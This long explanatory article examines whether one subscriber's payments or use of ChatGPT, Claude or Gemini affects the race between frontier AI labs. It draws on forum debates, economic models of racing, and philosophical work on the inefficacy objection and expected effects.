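# Does one person's use of frontier AI products affect the race between AI labs?

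## What it would mean for one user to affect the race

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sell a $20-a-month subscription to their AI assistants, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Get You a Model*, a newsletter essay, urges its readers to pay for one. Some people who subscribe, or are thinking about it, believe these companies are racing to build more powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. They have asked whether one subscription speeds up the race.

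Whether one user affects the race is a question about cause and effect, though it is easily confused with one about right and wrong. The forum question *how should one feel morally about using chatbots* imagines a man who killed your family, got away with it and now runs the best restaurant in town. It supposes that most people would refuse to eat there, even though one dinner would do no harm. People can refuse to use AI products on similar grounds, whatever the facts about revenue and computer chips. But many of the people who argue over subscriptions care about consequences, and for them the answer depends on what one customer's money and use do.

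### How the question arose

OpenAI began selling its $20 subscription in February 2023 and a month later gave subscribers access to GPT-4, then its strongest model. On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and the dangers of AI, the user nem asked *Is it a bad idea to pay for GPT-4?* Nem did not want to accelerate an arms race and thought that paying was a good way to be "a raindrop in a dangerous flood". Nem planned to donate the same amount each month to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, and to think of the price as $40, with half going to safety.

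Most of the replies took the effect to be tiny, but they did not agree on its direction. One person imagined $60 a quarter nudging a revenue figure up to the next round number, and some employee working slightly harder because of it. Another wondered whether a very profitable GPT-4 might make OpenAI's executives less willing to gamble on a successor, and whether a crowd of subscribers might use up the company's computing capacity and price out researchers who needed it. (That commenter called both ideas "galaxy-brained".)

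In the same year, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good with limited resources, listed three reasons for boycotting paid ChatGPT and three against. The reasons for a boycott were the wish not to fund a possible disaster, the credibility that campaigners gain by making a sacrifice, and the precedent of vegans and of climate activists who do not fly. As reasons against, the contributor suggested that systemic change matters far more than personal purchases, that people who worry about AI need to understand it, and that more productive workers can give more to safety charities. Only the first of the six reasons concerns the effect of a payment on OpenAI. Much of the later argument also mixes that effect with other considerations.

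*Why not just boycott LLMs?*, another post from that period, relied more on the comparison with meat. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind these assistants.) Vegans often hear that the animal is already dead and that there are too few vegans to affect the market. The post replied that these numbers change, and that the number of vegans in Germany doubled between 2016 and 2020. It argued for starting a boycott early, while people were still forming habits of using AI at work.

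The next wave came in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the OpenAI team responsible for keeping far more capable AI under control, left the company and OpenAI dissolved the team. In *Cancelling GPT subscription*, adekcz (2024) found this unacceptable and asked readers to cancel too. The post also asked them to stop using the free version, since their conversations might be worth more to OpenAI than their money.

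By October 2025, MichaelDickens (2025) had estimated in *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription?* that offsetting each dollar spent on a subscription would take a donation of $0.87 to AI safety charities. In February 2026, the forum was discussing a public campaign against ChatGPT in the thread *bregman makes a decent case for boycotting chat gpt*, and many users left ChatGPT that year.

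### The labs and their race

A frontier lab is a company that develops AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the standard examples. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, defines the frontier relative to the most advanced AI today, so the standard changes as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) includes companies that train models from scratch and those that significantly extend the abilities of an existing frontier model. A firm that only buys access for its staff is a customer, not a frontier lab.

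Labs use computing power, or compute, mainly for training and inference. Training makes the model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and a further stage refines the resulting model, partly by rewarding answers that people prefer. Inference is running the trained model to answer a request, such as planning a trip or fixing code. Newer models often work through intermediate steps before answering, so an answer takes more compute than it used to.

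A subscriber buys inference. Whether buying inference leads to more training, or sooner training, is most of what people disagree about.

Race dynamics are the pressure on rival labs to develop AI faster, or with less caution, because others may get ahead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, describes developers and countries rushing to build and deploy AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some experimental evidence for the psychology. Human players chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice gave a larger immediate reward and moved a player along faster, but raised the chance of a setback for anyone who then won or tied. The paper reports that falling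 behind drove the unsafe choices.

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has modeled how much racing might speed up AI development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) follows three labs from the point where AI automates machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if the labs race and 69 months if they follow a common rule on how much compute goes to research. Neither number is a forecast, because the 18 months is an input taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but the gap between them gives an idea of how much difference racing might make.

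### Speed, direction and rivals

"Affecting the race" can mean changing how fast a lab moves, what it builds, or how its rivals respond. A customer might change one of these without changing the others.

In Gan's model, a lab's pace of research rises with the square root of the compute it devotes to research, and its stock of chips keeps growing. A lab that cuts research from 50 to 25 percent of its compute therefore takes 22.1 months to reach its goal instead of 18. If anything like this holds in reality, a one percent change in a lab's resources would change that time by well under one percent.

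What a lab builds is a separate question from how fast it builds. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers a lab that moves compute from its customers to safety research. Every new capability still arrives on its original date, but in the main scenario the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. These percentages again come from assumptions, but a lab can change what it builds without changing its speed even if they are wrong. On a smaller scale, customers might push a lab toward coding tools or companionship, or toward cheaper models rather than stronger ones. The last of these is the aim in *using older ai models as a form of boycott*, which considers using only old versions of ChatGPT so as not to add to the demand for new ones.

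In Gan's model, when one lab slows to the pace a common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. Even a customer who slowed OpenAI by a day would therefore slow the industry by a different amount. Many customers who leave one lab also go straight to another. The user who posted about cancelling in 2024 subscribed to Claude, from a company that user trusted more. A switch like that leaves total spending on frontier AI about the same but changes who is ahead. If companies behaved like the players in the experiment, the lab that lost ground might start to cut corners, although a game with human volunteers is weak evidence about companies this large.

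Neither of Gan's models can show whether a subscriber matters, because in both the stock of compute doubles every six months regardless of what customers pay. The models include customers' use of chips but leave out their contribution to buying them, which is what worries most people who ask about their $20 subscription.

### What counts as an effect

People who say that one customer "makes no difference" and people who say that every customer "contributes" sometimes agree on all the facts. Four terms help to distinguish these two claims.

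An act affects an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. For example, someone who buys the last loaf in a bakery affects whether the next person in the queue gets bread.

A person can contribute causally to an outcome without making a difference to it. Contributing means being part of what produced the outcome, even if it would have happened anyway. Suppose five people push a stalled car that any four of them could have moved. Each of them helped move the car, even though it would have moved without that person's push.

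The marginal effect is the effect of adding or removing one unit, as distinct from the average effect per unit. If a bus trip costs $200 and carries 40 passengers, the average cost is $5 per passenger, but a forty-first passenger who takes an empty seat adds a few cents of fuel.

An act's expected effect is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a raffle ticket with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $500 has an expected value of 50 cents, even though its holder will win either $500 or nothing.

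A year's subscription adds $240 to the lab's revenue, so it contributes causally to whatever that revenue buys. It may still make no difference, because the lab might have trained the same model and released it at the same time without the payment. Dividing the total effect of all subscribers by their number gives an average, but the marginal effect of one subscriber could be far smaller or larger. If, to use invented numbers, the payment had a one in ten million chance of changing a decision and bringing a model forward by a week, its expected effect would be to bring the model forward by about 0.06 seconds, though the actual effect would almost always be zero and very rarely a full week.

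People who replied to the restaurant question talked past each other on this point. Brendan Long believes that paying for ChatGPT adds no resources to AI development, because the big companies aren't short of money. This is a claim about whether paying makes a difference, and Long would reconsider if using ChatGPT influenced other people or if a boycott grew large enough for a company to notice. Another respondent, Alexei, is unmoved by the argument that one more subscriber hardly matters at the margin, because the margin is all the leverage any consumer has. Alexei may be right, but that leverage can still be small.

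### Three users and four channels

The first of three example customers pays $20 a month, or $240 a year, for an AI assistant and uses it for letters, recipes and some work.

The second is a researcher whose work or publications depend on the models. Gan is one. According to a note on the first page of the paper about racing labs, Claude, under Gan's direction, derived and checked the algebra, wrote the simulation code and edited the draft. A researcher may pay no more than the subscriber does, but other people read the researcher's work.

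The third customer is a business that pays $10 million a year, perhaps to run a customer-service chatbot on a lab's model. This is about what 42,000 subscribers spend, and one management decision can start or stop all of it.

Each user could affect a lab through payment, usage signals, the load they put on its computers, and their influence on other people.

The most obvious way a user could affect the race is by paying. A lab can spend the revenue on chips and staff, and can also show it to investors. In *how can i use ai without increasing ai risk*, a discussion from the days of GPT-4 and Claude 2, one contributor described a plan to limit both effects. The plan assumed that OpenAI would need four generations of products to become wildly successful and that each would matter equally. Someone who paid nothing until the fourth generation would then withhold 75 percent of the "mojo", meaning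 revenue plus the evidence of being a user, and still enjoy the best product.

Usage signals are what a lab learns from how people use its products: whether they stay, which answers they rate highly, what they complain about, and what their conversations contain. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers often gather this feedback after release and adjust their systems in response. Free users send these signals too. A researcher with unusually hard problems, or a business with thousands of similar ones, may send a different kind of signal than the subscriber's recipes do. People in the same discussion recommended switching off chat history to keep conversations out of the training data.

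The load a user adds could affect the race because chips are scarce. Every answer briefly occupies chips. In a filing that Gan quotes, Anthropic calls its compute "a single, fungible pool" that serves both customers and research, and says demand has historically exceeded capacity. A customer's use might therefore take chips from research, which would work against the effect of the payment. Some forum users also reckoned that labs were selling access below cost, so that a heavy user cost a lab more than the subscription brought in.

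Influence covers every effect a user has on other people's use. *Why not just boycott LLMs?* asked readers not to post AI-generated artwork to ten thousand followers, in the hope that a visible boycott would bring the companies bad press. The contributor with the four-generation plan intended to tell nobody about using AI except people who would vote to shut the whole field down. The subscriber's influence may amount to a recommendation over dinner. A business that adopts a model introduces it to all its staff and perhaps to its competitors. The researcher's influence depends on the research, since a paper written with Claude can advertise Claude, advance the technology, or argue for slowing it down.

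## The view that one customer makes no difference

Brendan Long's claim that paying for ChatGPT adds no resources to AI development is an instance of what philosophers call the inefficacy objection. Philosophers first raised it against the idea that people should stop buying factory-farmed meat because this would prevent suffering, and they have worked it out mostly using the example of chicken. But it applies to any product with a great many buyers.

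1. A producer changes its plans only when demand changes by a large amount.
2. One purchase therefore affects those plans only if it happens to take demand past a point where the producer reacts.
3. Demand usually stays well away from such points, so one purchase almost never does this.
4. On the rare occasions when it does, the change in production is too small to make up for the rarity.

According to the inefficacy objection, the expected effect of one purchase is close to zero, which is a stronger claim than that it is small. Someone who thinks that each subscriber speeds up AI by $240's worth a year already accepts that the effect is small, because $240 is small beside a frontier lab's revenue. The objection is that the expected effect is a tiny fraction of even that $240 share.

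### The T-shirt seller

Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan argued that the low odds of one purchase triggering a change are offset by the large size of that change, so each buyer's expected effect is an average share of the total. The philosopher Mark Budolfson (2018) answers them in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences* with a story about Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement.

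Richard prints 20,000 shirts at the start of each month. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and at the end of each month a neighbor buys the rest at about cost and burns them in a stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month. So the 18,001st sale in a month would add 5,000 shirts to the next month's production.

A purchase would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the 18,001st to add one shirt in expectation. Given Richard's sales history, the chance is far lower. Suppose monthly sales follow a bell curve centered on 15,000 and fall between 14,000 and 16,000 about 95 percent of the time. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt in a given month is then about 1 in 80 billion, and it would take about 16 million purchases to add one shirt in expectation.

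The unsold shirts are a buffer that absorbs small changes in demand. Richard's buffer is very large, but Budolfson thinks the size of a buffer matters less than its reliability. A comparable case is an election in which one candidate has a dependable lead. Some number of votes would still flip the result, but everybody knows the count will end up far from that number, so a voter has almost no chance of casting the deciding vote.

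Real supply chains have buffers too. Supermarkets sell out-of-date meat to dog food plants. Ranchers who graze cattle on leased government land need scarce permits, and they tend to raise as many animals as the permits allow, whatever the price of beef. Even if one shopper moved the price of cattle by a cent, the size of the herds would hardly change. Budolfson similarly argues that switching off the lights at home changes the voltage in the neighborhood by an amount that no power station can measure.

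As Budolfson points out, the argument oddly implies that farmers could make their customers blameless, at least judged strictly by consequences, by raising and wasting so many extra animals that no single purchase could matter.

### Lumpy supply chains

Chignell's *Inefficacy, Despair, and Difference-Making* applies the objection to industrial meat through a character called Oppy, who thinks factory farming is wrong and so avoids its products. Oppy then learns that the supply chain for chicken is "lumpy". The restaurant orders from a supplier, the supplier from a farmer, and the farmer from an incubator, all in large lots. If a sandwich contains a twentieth of a chicken, Oppy might have guessed that buying one had a 5 percent chance of causing a chicken's death. The true chance is far lower, because the sandwich would have to complete a lot at every stage, in a month when seasonal swings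 and waste did not hide the extra demand. If that happened, the incubator might hatch another 5,000 chickens. Oppy concludes that it will never happen and starts buying chicken again, while still believing that factory farming is wrong.

Chignell's argument depends on whether supply chains work this way, which Chignell does not claim to have shown. A second character, Hope, keeps boycotting for other reasons but finds the odds demoralizing. Chignell suggests that Hope might take her own abstaining as evidence that many other people will find the same reasons convincing. Similarly, a subscriber who cancels after bad news about a lab is probably not the only one. But Hope's choice would only be evidence of what others do and would not cause it.

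How close the effect is to zero depends on where the trigger lies. Michaelson, in *Act Consequentialism and Inefficacy*, imagines a butcher who orders another 25 chickens on any day when 23 have sold, and whose daily sales to other customers follow the roll of two twelve-sided dice. Michaelson concludes that the days when one more purchase tips the order will be "exceedingly rare", but they are not all that rare. The other customers must buy exactly 22 chickens, which happens on average once in 48 days, so one more purchase adds 25/48, or about half a chicken, to the expected order. Unlike Richard's trigger, the butcher's is well within the normal range of sales. Michaelson adds that the signal must also get past distributors, wholesalers and slaughterhouses. If each of these and the butcher passed on half of it, about 6 percent would reach the farm, which is a big reduction but still leaves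 a much larger effect than one shirt per 16 million purchases.

### From chickens to computer chips

The strongest version of the objection for AI starts from the fact that labs order computing capacity in very large blocks, years ahead, based on forecasts. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, most of it for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A year's subscription is about one part in 3.75 billion of that total.

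A planner at a lab might have to decide whether to order another block of capacity for $10 billion, which is what 42 million subscribers pay in a year. The planner looks at growth rates, contracts with large businesses, and the price and supply of chips. One account more or less does not change any digit in those figures. It also cannot affect the chips that serve the subscriber today, because the lab ordered them long ago.

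Much of the AI industry resembles the cattle trade. Ranchers fill their permits whether demand is slightly higher or slightly lower, and a lab that cannot get as many chips or as much electricity as it wants will likewise buy whatever it can get. Michaelson suspects that land and water limit meat production more than demand does. Anthropic's statement that demand has historically exceeded its capacity suggests that supply is also the tighter limit in AI. When a customer leaves a lab that is short of capacity, somebody else uses the chips.

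A producer may also not care much about sales. Michaelson imagines a global monopoly, Chicken Demon, whose billionaire owner enjoys torturing chickens and would raise as many as possible even at a loss. He sells the carcasses only because people will pay for them, so a boycott would save no chickens. No frontier lab is that indifferent to money, but Google can pay for its models with advertising revenue, and investors have funded other labs through years of losses because they expect AI to bring in far more than today's subscriptions do.

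This is a good argument, but the comparison with Richard fails in several ways. His sales had been flat for years, while revenue at the frontier labs has grown so fast that they keep passing points where they order more capacity, and it is hard to be confident at any moment that the next one is far away. This difference matters a great deal, because if Richard's monthly sales varied around 18,000 instead of 15,000, with the same spread, one more purchase would add about four shirts in expectation, which is more than an average share.

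Money also differs from paper T-shirts because it carries over from one year to the next. Budolfson stipulates that Richard's unsold shirts disintegrate after a month, so he starts each month with no leftover stock. Unused chip time can't be saved either. But a lab that takes in $240 less this year starts next year with $240 less, and shortfalls from different customers and years add up. A financial buffer can therefore delay the effect of a small change without erasing it.

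Budolfson argues that one person who eats chicken cannot expect to affect even the farms' revenue, because the signal from a purchase is lost in the chain of shops between the buyer and the farm. A subscriber pays OpenAI more or less directly, so the money does reach the lab. This leaves Long's version of the objection, in which the lab gets the money but would have done the same without it. That is very plausible for any single decision, such as whether to lease a data center. It is harder to believe about all of a lab's decisions taken together, since the $240 has to end up somewhere, even if only as a slightly smaller loss.

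Finally, Budolfson's argument is about buyers who know how the producer makes its plans. The philosopher Brian Hedden has replied that real buyers rarely know where the thresholds are or how close demand is to one. Asker (2023), who reports this exchange in *The problem of collective impact*, regards the dispute as largely empirical. A ChatGPT subscriber knows much less about OpenAI's plans than Richard's customer knows about the T-shirts.

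The objection is weaker for the business that pays $10 million a year. That is a thousandth of the hypothetical $10 billion block, still too little to decide the order alone, but the planner may well know this customer by name. For the researcher, the objection applies only to what the researcher pays, not to any influence the research has on other people.

### Contributing to what would happen anyway

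Some philosophers accept that one purchase makes no difference but deny that this settles the matter. Corey Katz, one of them, compares two shoppers in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* (2023). Aisha is considering a dress from Bob, who runs a cart in a mall and tells her that enslaved children made it. Carla is considering a similar dress from Big Box, a national chain. Bob might notice one lost sale, but Big Box would not. If making a difference were all that mattered, Aisha could avoid doing wrong by buying her slave-made dresses from Big Box instead. By the same reasoning, someone worried about AI should subscribe to the largest lab, because it is the least likely to notice one subscription.

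Katz thinks that both women would be complicit because they would contribute causally to the wrong. Suppose that Big Box would drop the dresses if fewer than 10,000 people bought them each year, and that Carla would be buyer number 1,000,001. Big Box's conduct is then overdetermined, meaning that it has more causes than necessary, like the movement of the stalled car with five people pushing. In Katz's own example, 10,000 strangers each throw a rock at a man, all the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. It would be strange to say that none of the throwers had a part in his death.

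A test from legal theory supports this intuition. It counts a condition as a cause if that condition was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. Suppose a measure needs three votes to pass and gets four, from A, B, C and D. The measure would have passed without A. But the votes of A, B and C were sufficient together, and the votes of B and C alone were not. So A's vote was a cause of the result, and by the same reasoning so were the other three.

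The subscriber passes this test easily. Suppose that a lab will train its next model if at least 40 million people subscribe, and that 50 million do. Each subscriber belongs to many groups of exactly 40 million, any of which would be too small without that person. By this test, all 50 million contributed to the model, even though it would have appeared on the same day if any one of them had not subscribed.

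Katz points out that a person who takes a discarded dress from the dumpster behind Big Box probably contributes nothing, because no money reaches the company. People who use only the free version of ChatGPT also pay nothing, but they do send usage signals, so their case is not quite the same.

Katz admits that the test has a weakness, which is that it counts very small contributions. Katz adopts Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's account of complicity, in which the wrongness of an act depends on the badness of the main wrong multiplied by the size of the act's contribution to it. With a million other buyers, the result may be close to zero. Turning on a gas oven creates a very small risk of killing someone, and we do not usually think it wrong. To explain why Carla should not buy the dress, Katz has to add other kinds of reasons, which concern her integrity, her character and her respect for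 the people who made it. A subscriber might cancel for similar reasons, but they have no bearing on how fast the lab moves, because by hypothesis the next model arrives on the same date either way.

### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, thinks that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to whether it happens. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of people who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton in that year's US election. Many of them felt that their vote would do something towards electing her, though they didn't imagine that she would win by one vote. Nefsky argues that they were right that their votes could help to elect her, even though no single vote would decide the result.

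Nefsky does not think every contribution helps. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023) describes three walkers who meet two starving hikers near a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One walker has a $5 bill, one has a $10 bill and the third has only a quarter. The two bills buy three bars, and adding the quarter brings the total to $15.25, which still buys three. By adding the quarter, the third walker would be taking part, in a sense, but would not be helping at all.

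As Asker sets out the account, an act helps only if two things are possible at the time: the outcome might fail to happen, at least partly because too few people act in that way, and it might happen, at least partly because enough of them do. Asker gives the example of a sinking ship whose passengers are bailing water with buckets. Pumps that never fail will start by themselves just before it is too late. The bailing may end up saving the ship, but no passenger with a bucket helped to save it, because the ship was safe all along.

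Nefsky distinguishes between open cases, where the outcome still depends on what people do, and closed cases, where it is already settled. In an example of Derek Parfit's, 10,000 people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for 10,000 men suffering from thirst in the desert. Each pint gives each man one more drop, too little for him to notice. According to Nefsky, the case is open and a pint can help. If a machine were going to fill the cart regardless, the case would be closed and the pint would be superfluous.

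Whether a subscriber makes a difference depends on whether the outcome would happen without them, and that varies by outcome. It is almost settled that some company will train a stronger model next year. Several labs are trying to, and investors or advertising would probably cover a fall in subscriptions at any one of them, so one subscriber does very little to bring that about.

It is much less certain whether one particular lab can keep up its pace for the next five years. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes a company that must pay for its computing while its customers can leave, and whose margins would suffer if demand slowed. A lab in that position might have to cut back partly because too few people subscribed. On Nefsky's account, each subscription could therefore help keep the lab going, and each cancellation could help slow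 it down.

A defender of the inefficacy objection might answer that a subscriber's $240 adds no capacity, since a lab buys capacity in blocks and the last few dollars aren't enough for another one. But nobody outside the lab knows how close it is to affording the next block, and the lab can keep any leftover money for later purchases.

Nefsky's account gives the subscriber a better answer than Katz's does, since it separates the outcomes that subscriptions could affect from those they could not. But James Fanciullo argues in *What is the point of helping?* that it goes wrong in a range of cases, and that it may leave us with no reason to help in any case. Nefsky also allows that a reason to help gets weaker when the person's causal role is smaller or the outcome is closer to being settled. Asker argues that in complicated cases such as climate change, laws and technology may matter so much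 more than individual choices that the reason to help becomes as weak as one based on a tiny chance of making a difference. The same could be true of AI, where chip supply, investor mood and government policy all affect a lab's pace.

### Should the reason match the expected effect?

In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) turn this worry about strength into a general requirement. People have limited time and money to divide among many causes, so an account of why we should contribute to a cause must let us rank contributions. They argue that it can do this only if, other things equal, the strength of a reason to contribute is proportional to the contribution's expected benefit.

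Elections raise a difficulty for Nefsky's account. In a US presidential election with even odds, a voter in an arbitrary state might have a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the result. On Nefsky's account, the same voter has a 50 percent chance of helping the better candidate win, because the vote will have helped if that candidate wins. The second chance is 30 million times the first, and it is not obvious how much weight a 50 percent chance of "helping" should carry.

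Nye and colleagues borrow a distinction from the philosopher Alex Kaiserman. We can measure a contribution by how far the outcome depended on it, or by how large a part it played among the causes that together produced the outcome. To see which measure should guide a choice, they imagine two people who have taken poison. One needs a single dart of antidote to survive and the other needs two. Two rescuers have already fired, one at each person, and you have the last dart. Your dart would be enough to save the person who needs one, so it would play a large part in their survival, but they will survive without it. You should fire at the person who needs two, because they will die without your dart, even though it is only half of what they need.

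They also use a similar example to argue against Nefsky directly. A new union organizer can join the day shift or the night shift. The day shift needs three organizers, and three other workers will come forward if a childcare bill passes, which has a 50 percent chance of happening. The night shift needs four, and the newcomer has a 50 percent chance of persuading three others to join. The newcomer is certain to make no difference on the day shift, which will have either enough organizers already or far too few, but has a 50 percent chance of being decisive on the night shift. The outcome is equally open in both campaigns, so openness cannot explain why the night shift is the better choice.

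Nefsky could reply that Parfit's desert shows why we should not judge whether an act helps by whether the outcome depends on it. If no single pint changes how any of the men feels, nobody's pint has any expected benefit by that measure, but people should obviously fill the cart. This description of the desert is controversial. The reply would not help the subscriber much in any case, because it relies on differences too small for anyone to feel. A lab's spending and a model's release date can change even if nobody notices, for example when the lab runs its chips for one more hour or releases the model a minute earlier.

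If the proportionality requirement is right, part of the reply still holds. Nye and colleagues suggest that Nefsky could keep the idea of helping and measure its degree by how easily the act could have been decisive. A voter whose candidate won could truthfully say "I helped", though only to a minute degree, and they suspect that many people would find this more inspiring than a 1 in 60 million chance of being decisive. Similarly, a subscriber whose lab pulls ahead will have helped it do so. But the help would matter no more than the expected effect of the $240. If Budolfson's reasoning holds for AI, the subscriber's contribution, though real, gives almost no reason to cancel.

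Unlike Budolfson, Nye and colleagues think that voting and avoiding harmful products often have substantial expected benefits, because the rare decisive act can do enormous good. For a subscriber, the dispute is over how likely one account is to change what a lab does, and how large that change would be.

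## The view that each customer has an average share of the effect in expectation

Singer, Norcross and Kagan argue that each buyer has, in expectation, an average share of the total effect. If a producer raises output by N units at every Nth purchase, a buyer has a 1 in N chance of causing an increase of N units. The expected effect of buying one unit is therefore one more unit, however large N is.

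Norcross gave a numerical example in 2004, which Budolfson quotes and then disputes. Suppose that Americans eat 25 chickens a year each, and that the industry breeds 250,000 fewer birds a year for every 10,000 people who give up chicken, but doesn't respond to smaller numbers. Someone who gives up chicken then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sparing 250,000 birds a year. The expected reduction is 25 birds a year, which is what the person used to eat. Norcross was guessing at the 10,000, but the expected reduction doesn't depend on it. If the industry responded only to every million people, the chance would be a hundred times smaller and the number of birds a hundred times larger.

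The same reasoning applies to a lab. Suppose that a lab orders another $10 billion block of computing capacity each time its yearly revenue rises by $10 billion. A $240 subscription has about a 1 in 42 million chance of triggering the next order, so it adds $240 of capacity in expectation. A business that pays $10 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance and adds $10 million. The claim is only that the subscription doesn't add far less than $240 of capacity in expectation, and nobody in this debate thinks that it adds more.

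### Triggers and imperceptible effects

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) describes two ways many small acts can add up to a harm. In a triggering case, most of the acts do nothing and a few set off a large change. For example, taking one extra fish from a village lake usually makes no difference, but at some point one more leaves too few for the stock to replenish itself. In a case of imperceptible differences, every act changes something, but by too little for anyone to notice. Kagan's example is a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person. Each switch raises the current by too little for the victim to feel, but together they cause agony.

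The argument from expected effects works only for triggers. A fisher has a small chance of causing a collapse, but a person at the torture machine seems to have no chance of making the pain worse. Kagan answers that purely imperceptible cases can't exist. If we asked the victim "are you in pain?" after every switch, the answer would be no at the start and yes at the end, so it must change at some switch. Hedden (2020), in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that if the last state hurts more than the first, at least one switch must have made the pain slightly worse, even if the victim could not tell which. Chickens and computer chips don't raise this puzzle, because anyone can count the birds a farm hatches and the chips a lab orders.

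Kagan explains the trigger with a butcher who orders a new crate of 25 chickens whenever 25 have sold. Kagan points out that, depending on the total number of sales, either every customer makes a difference to how many crates the butcher orders or none does. If exactly 75 people buy a chicken today, all 75 make a difference, because the butcher would have ordered one crate fewer if any one of them had stayed at home. If 67 people buy one, nobody makes a difference. The 50th sale triggers the second crate, but if that customer had stayed at home, the next one would have triggered it instead. By the same reasoning, either every subscriber makes a difference to whether a lab orders more chips or none does, depending on the total number of subscribers.

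A customer who knows nothing about the day's total has a 1 in 25 chance of belonging to a crowd of the right size, so the expected effect is still one chicken. Kagan allows an exception for a customer who has proof that the butcher orders at multiples of 25 and that exactly 66 other people will buy today. That customer knows that buying a chicken will not affect the butcher's order. The customer in Budolfson's T-shirt story is in much the same position, knowing both the seller's threshold and the long record of sales well below it. Kagan and Budolfson therefore agree about what a fully informed customer should expect, but disagree about how well informed real customers are.

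### When the expected effect is one unit

A little arithmetic shows how much a customer would need to know. Suppose that other people's total demand follows a bell curve with standard deviation *s*, so that it lands within *s* of the expected figure about two-thirds of the time. The producer has thresholds spaced *k* units apart and adds *k* units of output whenever demand crosses one. An extra purchase changes output only if everyone else's demand stops exactly one unit short of a threshold. The probability of this is, very nearly, the height of the bell curve at the threshold, which statisticians call the probability density. Adding up all the thresholds gives:

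expected effect = *k* × (sum of the probability densities at the thresholds)

The table works this out for steps of 1,000 units. Each entry is the number of units that one purchase adds in expectation.

| Distance from expected demand to the nearest threshold | *s* = 100 | *s* = 200 | *s* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.99 | 1.99 | 1.01 |
| 250 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.00003 | 0.18 | 0.99 |

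When *s* is 500, it hardly matters where the thresholds are. The curve is so wide that as one threshold moves away from the middle, another moves in to replace it, and the expected effect always lies between about 0.99 and 1.01 times an average share. When *s* is 100, the whole curve can fit between two thresholds. The expected effect of a purchase is then almost zero if demand is likely to fall midway between them, and about four times an average share if demand is likely to fall right at one. The T-shirt seller belongs in the column for *s* = 100, because his sales vary by about a tenth of the 5,000 shirts he would add.

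All of this assumes that the customer knows where the thresholds are. If the customer has no idea, the expected effect is one unit in every column. At any level of demand, one in every 1,000 possible positions of the thresholds leaves demand exactly one unit short of a threshold. The customer therefore has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding 1,000 units, which is an expected effect of one unit whatever the shape of the curve. The very high and very low numbers in the *s* = 100 column average out to one over all the positions. Buffers therefore reduce the expected effect only for someone who knows that demand is far from a threshold.

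Customers don't gain influence by not knowing how close a shop is to its next order. Imagine 1,000 shops that look identical from the street. Each orders 1,000 units at a time, and each needs a different number of sales, from 1 to 1,000, before it orders again. One extra purchase in every shop would trigger exactly one order. A customer in one of these shops will probably have no effect, but can't tell whether this is the shop where the purchase would add 1,000 units.

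The average is one unit only if output rises as much as demand in the long run. If the producer added 760 units for every 1,000 more that customers demanded, the average would be 0.76.

Aylsworth and Pham (2020), in *Consequentialism, Collective Action, and Causal Impotence*, built a simple model of this kind for a burger chain. A steer yields about 570 pounds of beef, enough for 4,560 two-ounce burgers, and the chain can't slaughter part of a steer. When a customer called Jack buys a burger, he therefore has about a 1 in 4,560 chance of causing the death of one more steer, however many other customers there are. Aylsworth and Pham regard this as a difficulty for Singer's side, because Jack could eat a burger every Friday for thirty years and still be "highly unlikely" to affect a single steer. By their figures, though, the chance is about 29 percent, which isn't very low, and he would have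 eaten about a third of a steer. In their model, Jack's expected effect is an average share, which is small because a steer is large. But they are right that the argument doesn't settle in general whether eating meat is wrong, since that depends on facts such as the size of the animal.

### How much a customer can know

In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) accept Budolfson's point that the chance of triggering an increase of N units need not be 1 in N, so they start instead from what happens when many people buy more. They cite an estimate that if Americans bought a million more chickens, farms would produce about 760,000 more, with the shortfall due mostly to price adjustments. They then ask how far the expected effect of one purchase could fall below this average of 0.76 chickens per chicken bought.

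Their answer relies on uncertainty about demand. In 2022 a well-informed shopper could predict that Americans would eat between 9 and 10 billion chickens that year, but not whether the figure would be 9.601 or 9.602 billion. Isaacs and colleagues suppose that the shopper's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 10 million chickens. The chance that consumption falls within any range of one million is then at most about 4 percent. From this they prove that one purchase adds at least 0.76 − (2 × 0.04) = 0.68 chickens in expectation. The 2 comes from their assumption that a million extra purchases add at most two million chickens in expectation.

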